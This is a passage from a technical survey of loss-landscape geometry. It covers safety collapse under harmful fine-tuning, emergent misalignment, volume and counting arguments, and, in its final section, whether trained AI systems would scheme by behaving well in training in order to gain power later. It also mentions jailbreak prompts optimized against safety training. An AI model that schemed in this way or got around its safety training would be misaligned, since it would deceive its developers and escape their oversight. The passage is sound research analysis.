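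Then they looked for the worst direction, using gradients to find the change of a given length that hurt the model most. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. They also followed three directions that fine-tuning had produced, stretched to the length of the random ones:

- The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved like a random one.
- After training on ordinary instructions, the basin was narrower and had steeper sides.
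- After ten training steps on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly along the direction, while maths, coding and general knowledge survived about as well as along a random one.

The paper's abstract describes adversarial fine-tuning as moving along nearly worst-case directions. The last result suggests that these directions are nearly worst-case only for safety and may be ordinary for other behaviours.

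A parameter change can be harmful even if its cosine with an important direction is small. *AsFT* (2025) compared the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version with a direction of harmful fine-tuning. Their cosine was only about 10^−4, yet the model tolerated much less movement along the harmful direction than along the alignment direction. The alignment direction is only one vector, so a change perpendicular to it can still damage safety through other directions.

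Robustness to random noise still helps against milder changes. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights while adding noise to the weights at each step. This widened the basin, and the model lost less of its ability in later fine-tuning than models trained with other methods. Random noise can also improve safety. Peng and colleagues tested prompts that attackers had optimized to get past the safety training of particular models, and slight random changes to the weights made many of these attacks fail. The attacks were an exception to the usual robustness because the prompts were tuned to the exact weights.

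### Single critical weights

Some of the exceptional directions change only one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its text became gibberish. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

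They found at most six *super weights* in any model. The one in Llama-7B is in an early layer, where it greatly amplifies an already large signal. The amplified signal passes through all later layers at the same strength for every prompt and helps keep common words such as "the" from dominating the output. Restoring the signal after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

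Random changes would almost never reveal a super weight. Noise of 0.001 per weight changes it by only about 0.001, and removing a random 1% of all weights has only a 1% chance of removing it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) removed the largest weights in two OLMo models without effect, confirming that size is not a reliable guide. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in the signals entering and leaving certain layers, which takes a single prompt.

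### Where near-orthogonality predicts well

The orthogonality argument is stronger when it concerns two largely unrelated changes. For example, a company may fine-tune a LoRA adapter, a small set of learned weight changes, and later receive an updated base model. The PortLLM method adds the old adapter to the new weights without any training or data. *The Blessing of Dimensionality* (Woodring, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's success to the near-orthogonality of directions in high-dimensional spaces.

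Let Δ be the adapter's change and δ the change from the base model's update. To second order, the loss on the adapter's task contains one term that involves both,

ΔᵀHδ,

where H is now the Hessian of that task's loss. If δ were random, this term would typically be about |HΔ|·|δ|/√d, which is tiny. But Δ and δ can be exactly perpendicular and still interact through H, just as x and s did in the loss −x − cxs. Near-orthogonality is enough only if the curvature does not link the two changes.

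The evidence on whether adapters still work after the base model is updated is mixed, as one would expect if this link varies. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that old adapters lost some performance on updated models but consistently did better than no adapter. The loss depended on the kind of update. Gu, Fu and colleagues report in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that adapters often lose a substantial share of their performance.

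Weight arithmetic relies on the same idea. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a *task vector*. Adding several task vectors to the original model gave it several skills at once, and the vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. *LoRAtorio* (2025) explains why low-rank changes can combine in this way. An adapter adds a matrix product AB to a weight matrix, so it has no effect on an input z for which Bz = 0. Two adapters interfere little if each has little effect on the other's inputs.

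Unsuitable adapters can also raise measured interference. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that public collections include some adapters made for a different version of the base model and others that barely change the model. Including these raised the measured interference by about 10 percentage points.

Perpendicular changes are not always compatible. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) finds that adapters trained on separately pretrained models are nearly perpendicular, although their training does not push them apart. This may be because the models use different internal coordinates, in which case an adapter from one can be meaningless in another.

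### Narrow data and broad change

Training on a narrow topic can have broad effects, which would not happen if updates behaved like random directions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single area, such as car maintenance. Fine-tuning on good advice in the same areas did not have this effect.

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the tendency to give bad advice is 3u + vm, where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight u controls a general tendency and v a purely medical one. Training on bad medical advice requires 3u + v = 1. One narrow solution is u = 0 and v = 1. But gradient descent starting at u = v = 0 moves u three times as fast as v, because u has three times the effect, and ends at u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. The tendency to give bad advice on non-medical questions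 is then 0.9. This general solution is also closer to the starting point, at a distance of 0.32 compared with 1 for the narrow solution. Adding good advice on other topics to the training data would force u to zero.

Real models are much more complicated, but some findings fit this picture. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and topic. None improved broad alignment without raising the training loss, so changing the schedule alone did not lead training to a narrow solution.

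The general tendency need not be about harm. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on false but harmless answers, for example in mathematics, also caused broad misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The models gave the wrong answers, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true ones. Presenting a false fact as part of a coherent story led to deeper belief in it and less misalignment. The same false statement can therefore have different side effects, depending on which existing tendencies the training strengthens.

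### How to test a direction

The orthogonality argument requires the direction to be independent of the subspace. A randomly drawn direction is independent of any subspace fixed before the draw, even one that depends on the trained weights. A gradient direction may not be independent of the subspace, because the new task and the old behaviour use many of the same weights and internal signals.

One can measure the link by computing the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and the gradients of the log-probabilities of safe responses, then comparing their cosines with the chance level of 1/√d. In 7 billion dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 is more than 800 times the chance level, even though the angle is 89.4 degrees. The resulting drop in the log-probability of safe responses is about ½λD²cos², where λ is the curvature along the sensitive direction and D is the length of the update. With λ = 100, D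 = 10 and a cosine of 0.01, the log-probability falls by 0.5 on average, which corresponds to a drop of roughly 40% in the probability of a safe response.

If the cosines are at chance level, the next quantity to check is Hg, which shows whether the path will bend towards the sensitive directions. Both measurements describe only the current weights, so developers need to repeat them as training proceeds.

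## Volume and counting arguments about trained networks

A common argument about trained networks holds that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, settings of type A fill far more volume than settings of type B, so training will almost certainly end in one of type A. Researchers have used this argument to explain why networks predict well on new data, and also to predict that advanced AI systems will deceive their developers. The argument requires a measure of volume and a way to estimate it. Because a trained network is not a random point in parameter space, it also requires a reason to think that gradient descent favours large volumes.

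The choice of measure matters because volume depends on coordinates. Suppose a weight w lies between 0 and 1, and type A consists of all settings with w below 0.01. Type A fills 1% of the range of w. If an engineer writes w = u² and draws u uniformly instead, type A fills 10% of the range of u, because u only has to be below 0.1. The network can compute the same functions in both cases. Most researchers use the distribution of the initial weights as their measure.

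Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so its probability of reaching a low-loss region depends on how many starting points lead there, which can differ greatly from the region's volume. Suppose a weight ranges from 0 to 10, and the loss has a valley 0.1 wide at w = 2, a valley 1 wide at w = 9, and a ridge at w = 8. If the starting point is uniformly random, 80% of runs start below the ridge and end in the first valley, although the second is ten times as wide.

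### Random weights favour simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights for a small relu network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 possible functions with these inputs and output, about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost never produce the same function twice. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly, and all of the frequent ones were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly.

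The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln N), where N = 2^128. Under this rule, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41. Ten billion draws can test the rule over only the first ten or so of these 39 orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation. Using a different Gaussian or uniform distribution as the measure on the weights barely changed the pattern.

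Simple functions fill more volume because they leave more of the weights free. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for relu networks with bounded weights. Suppose a small network with w units in each of d layers computes the target function. A larger network, with W units in each of D layers, contains the small one if w units per layer have the right connections to each other and almost no input from the rest. This restricts about wW weights per layer and leaves the others free. If each restricted weight must fall within a fraction 1/q of its range, these settings fill about q^(−wWD) of the parameter space.

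Now consider the settings that are wrong on more than a share t of new inputs. Each of them fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is below e^(−tn). On average, the bad settings that survive the training data therefore fill a share of at most e^(−tn). Once tn is well above wWD ln q, the good settings outweigh them. A random setting that fits the data is then wrong on at most about

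wWD ln(q)/n

of new inputs, where ln q grows at most in proportion to d, apart from logarithms. For a target that needs 10 units in each of 3 layers, and a network with 1,000 units in each of 10 layers, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights, so the guarantee depends much more on the target's size than a count of weights would suggest.

Wrong labels weaken the result considerably. If m of the n labels are wrong, the bound includes a term of order Wmd/n. With 1% wrong labels in the example, this term is 30, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also concerns a uniformly random fit, which nobody can sample in practice for a network of useful size.

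### Random fits compared with gradient descent

Valle Pérez and colleagues derived guarantees for trained networks by assuming that stochastic gradient descent samples the weight settings with zero training error almost uniformly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tested a version of this assumption about the functions that networks compute. For each task, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks until they fitted the training data, and counted how often each labelling of a set of test examples appeared. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each labelling.

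The two probabilities agreed well across several architectures, datasets and optimizers. They ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found mainly the few functions that random weights were most likely to produce. Batch size, learning rate and optimizer had smaller effects. However, the estimates for random weights came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which may behave differently from finite ones.

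One can avoid the approximation by drawing random weights until some fit the data, a method called *guess and check*. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that it matched the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent when there were few training examples. They proposed that networks generalize because good solutions fill much more volume than bad ones, and that the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions is secondary. This is now called the *volume hypothesis*.

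*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that this match depended on a poor choice of initial weights. The study trained 2,000 networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard, smaller initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications the same.

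Large initial weights hinder gradient descent because they make the network's outputs large. As soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny, so training practically stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check, and it improved almost all of them, although they already fitted the training data perfectly.

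Widening the networks improved their performance under gradient descent but hardly changed it under guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and did worse or no better under gradient descent.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices has to reproduce an unknown matrix from a few measurements. They proved that as the width grows, the accuracy of guess and check on unseen measurements can fall to that of random weights drawn without looking at the data, whereas gradient descent is known to do well. For a product of two matrices, this happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms. With enough width, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing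 some of them provides no information about the others.

Depth had the opposite effect in their theory. For linear networks with a suitable normalization, guess and check became perfect as the depth grew. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is almost a matrix of rank one. That helps if the unknown matrix also has rank one. Since depth hurt Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, whether the volume hypothesis holds seems to depend on the architecture and the task.

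It may also depend on the amount of data. Guess and check is feasible only for tiny datasets. If random networks labelled images like coin flips, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 about 4 billion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 images from ten classes using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. Its networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1.

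The algorithm walks through parameter space by flipping a few weights at a time. It estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and is more likely to accept moves to combinations with low estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which pushes the walk towards rarer ones, including perfect fits. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers.

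For the smallest network, the most common test accuracy among random perfect fits compares with gradient descent as follows:

| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
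| Clothing images | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing images | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing images | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage over random fits generally shrinks as the data grow. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who used more data and found that typical random fits often generalized as well as trained networks or better. The gap in percentage points did shrink, but on the digits the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. It is therefore uncertain whether the advantage disappears with more data, and the experiments covered only two-valued weights.

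Two networks with the same test accuracy can differ in robustness. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained on modular arithmetic with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with networks sampled according to volume. Both kinds solved the original task. After further training on noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on that task, while the AdamW-trained networks fell to about 75%. Training with AdamW had therefore found solutions that were less robust than is typical by volume, even though their accuracy was typical.

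### The volume around one trained network

Another approach starts from a trained network and measures how much of parameter space behaves like it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They counted a setting of the weights as a neighbour if, at every point on the straight line from the trained model to that setting, the predictions differed from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average. They estimated that a random draw from the distribution of initial weights had a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this neighbourhood.

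To get this number, they picked random directions from the trained weights and searched along each one for the distance r at which the predictions differed too much. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. But in high dimensions, a few rare directions can account for nearly all of this average.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A ball of the same volume would have radius 10, the geometric mean. But a line drawn from the centre in a random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.41. With 31 million dimensions, a volume estimate from any realistic number of random directions is too small by 26 million orders of magnitude.

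Scherlis and Belrose reduced this underestimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using the record of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. This raised the volume estimates a great deal, but nobody knows how close they are to the true values. The estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than computers usually use to store one. This number may be high partly because trained weights are unusually large for the distribution of initial weights, but the volume could also still be greatly underestimated.

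Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. The estimated volume shrank as Pythia trained, as expected if the model was learning more. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training images but badly on a separate "poison" set. It ended in a smaller neighbourhood than a normally trained classifier, although its neighbourhood had been larger until about when it began to overfit.

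They distinguish a strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly in proportion to volume and loss, from a weaker form that applies only to the choice between basins. They think the strong form is probably false. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvature 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and training starts from random points with the same spread along both. After ten units of time, gradient descent has shrunk the spread by a factor of 22,000 along the steep axis and by 10% along the flat one. The spread along the flat axis is then about 20,000 times as large as along the steep one, but it would be only 10 times as large under the sampling that the strong form describes.

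The weaker form is compatible with this, but the volume of a single basin is not enough to test it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that good solutions can dominate even if each lies in a small basin, as long as there are enough of them. A test would need the total volume over all basins, and nobody can list the basins of a large network.

### Singular learning theory

The volume of a neighbourhood also depends on how strictly one defines it. *Singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast the volume shrinks as the definition tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, for small ε this volume behaves like

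V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, c is a constant, and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. When λ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly, so more parameter settings are nearly as good as the minimum.

If the loss curves upward in all d directions, the allowed region is an ellipsoid. Its radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Statisticians call such models regular. For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.

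The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross. Take the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1. The condition for a loss below ε is |w₁w₂| < √ε, and integrating over the square gives an area of

4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Lowering ε from 10^−4 to 10^−6 shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area, but the region around the cross only to about a seventh, from 0.224 to 0.032. The Hessian is zero at the centre of the cross, so counting only the curved directions there would wrongly give λ = 0.

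According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), λ does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. This avoids part of the trouble with choosing a measure. A change that is not invertible can alter λ. For example, writing w = u² turns the loss w² into u⁴, which halves λ from 1/2 to 1/4, because the map from u to w flattens out at zero. The choice of architecture can therefore change λ without changing the functions that a network can compute.

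In Bayesian statistics, λ matters for choosing between solutions. With n examples, the probability that the data assign to the neighbourhood of a solution with loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL)·n^(−λ).

If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller λ, which is why *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining the choice among equally good algorithms. With a million examples and λ values of 50 and 60, the odds are 10^60 to one. But if the solution with the larger λ had a loss 0.00014 lower per example, that would cancel the advantage, and with more data an even smaller difference would be enough. Since gradient descent isn't an ideal Bayesian sampler, these odds may not apply to it.

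Volume comparisons also depend on the constant c, which λ does not include. Two regular minima in the same billion-dimensional space have the same λ, but if their curvatures differ by 1% in every direction, their volumes differ enormously, as with the basins in pretraining.

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate as

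λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network).

The samples come from a process that combines gradient steps with random noise, and a spring-like pull of strength γ keeps them near the trained weights. The parameter β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise. Along a direction with curvature h, the noise raises the average loss just enough to contribute

½·nβh/(nβh + γ)

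to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 if the curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and close to 0 if it is far below. On a quadratic bowl, λ̂ is therefore half the number of directions that are curved enough to notice, and the researcher's settings determine what is enough. In a network whose curvatures fell like 1/i over many millions of directions, halving γ could nearly double the estimate.

Researchers have applied this estimator and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model, which scores answers, with 9 billion. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), this work had no independently known mechanism inside the models to check the estimates against and no standard for how far the samples may move from the trained weights. It also had not separated the estimate from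 the Fisher information. Estimates at this scale may therefore be useful for comparing models or parts of models, but treating one as an absolute count of effective parameters is risky.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the allowed difference in predictions for Pythia 31M, the volume shrank at the rate of a regular model, with an exponent of about half the number of weights. Estimates of λ are normally much lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest the discrepancy comes from measuring changes in predictions instead of loss, or from using a Gaussian distribution, which cuts off flat directions.

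### Solutions that are common but hard to find

In the *binary perceptron* problem, algorithms find solutions that volume arguments would rule out. The problem has n weights, each +1 or −1, and m random constraints. In the symmetric version, each constraint requires the sum of the weights, each multiplied by a random Gaussian coefficient, to lie between −κ√n and κ√n. With n = 10,000, m = 5,000 and κ = 1, a random setting of the weights meets each constraint with a probability of 68%, so the expected number of solutions is about 10^2,180.

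Almost all of the solutions in the example are isolated. Flipping one weight changes each weighted sum only slightly, but many of the sums are already close to their limits. For a typical solution, a single flip breaks about 28 of the 5,000 constraints on average. The chance that a given flip breaks none is about e^(−28), so even among 10,000 possible flips, there is almost surely none that leads to another solution. An algorithm that improves its weights a little at a time therefore can't move through a series of nearly identical solutions.

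Yet simple algorithms solve perceptron problems when there are few constraints per weight. According to *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021), Carlo Baldassi and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that these algorithms find rare, large clusters that contain an exponentially small share of all solutions. In *Binary perceptron* (2021), Abbe, Li and Sly proved that with few enough constraints, a connected cluster of solutions stretches almost across the whole space, and they gave an efficient algorithm that finds solutions in it.

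Several results from 2026 suggest that this is the only way such algorithms can succeed. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) covers algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) extends the conclusion to algorithms that build up their answer as the data arrive. According to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026), it is still unknown whether efficient algorithms stop working exactly when the rare clusters disappear.

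When these algorithms succeed on the perceptron problem, they find solutions that are not isolated, although an argument from the number of solutions would predict an isolated one with near certainty. Real networks have continuous weights and many connected solutions, so they may behave differently. But the perceptron is a proven case in which knowing the share of each type of solution is not enough to predict which type an algorithm will find.

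### Counting the goals of a future AI

Counting arguments are most disputed when applied to *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25% that scheming would result if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than humans and understood its own situation.

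Carlsmith's argument starts from the observation that many different goals could lead to scheming. A model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to score well in training, because that would keep developers from changing its goal and would lead to its release. Far fewer goals match what the developers intended. In a strict version, all goals that lead to high scores are equally likely, so scheming is almost certain. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid them.

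Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. A classifier that fits its training data could label 10,000 new images from ten classes in 10^10,000 ways, and nearly all of these labellings are about 10% accurate, yet real classifiers do far better. The count fails because it weights every labelling equally, whereas training and the architecture strongly favour some of them. Likewise, a count of possible goals is not evidence about the outcome unless it reflects how likely training is to produce each one.

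This is a strong objection to the strict version. Evidence on random weights supports it, since even randomly chosen networks that fit 600 digit images classified 75% of new ones correctly. Defenders of the looser version can accept this and still say that nobody knows which goals training favours. They add that engineers learned by trial and error which networks generalize, and that before those trials it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting. There is no comparable record of trials for scheming.

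Good generalization is also weaker evidence against scheming than it looks. A classifier that had memorized its training images would fail on test images from the same source. A competent schemer would pass every such test, because it would misbehave only when it saw a real opportunity, and neither training nor testing would contain one. Madhow and Wang's theorem has the same limit because it bounds errors on new inputs from the training distribution, and a schemer that made no errors there would count as a good solution.

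The question is then how much parameter space each kind of model fills, which depends less on the number of possible goals than one might expect. Suppose that each extra bit of detail a network must encode halves its volume. If a schemer could have any of a million goals, and each takes 30 more bits than the intended goal because the network must also represent a plan to deceive, then all the schemers together fill about a thousandth of the volume of the intended kind. If each takes only 10 more bits, they fill about a thousand times its volume. A million goals offset only 20 extra bits, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how many extra bits scheming takes, which nobody has measured. Carlsmith's side can argue that the number is small, since a capable model already plans and understands its situation. The other side can argue that a model that does its task directly does not need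 the extra reasoning.

Even a reliable estimate of the volumes would not settle which solutions gradient descent reaches. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* allows for this by stating that the general argument applies only "absent any strong reason to expect" the rarer kind. Training rewards models at every step, and a model may acquire its goals before it understands that it is in training. If so, the outcome depends on which goals are easy to reach from that point, and a perceptron algorithm's success shows that the easily reached solutions can be an exponentially small minority.

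The poisoned classifier of Scherlis and Belrose is a small step towards measuring such things directly. It behaved indistinguishably from the normal classifier on clean training images, but its neighbourhood measured on those images was still smaller, so in this case the hidden bad behaviour did reduce the volume. The researchers hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, but they deliberately trained this classifier to fail, and it has no goals to hide.
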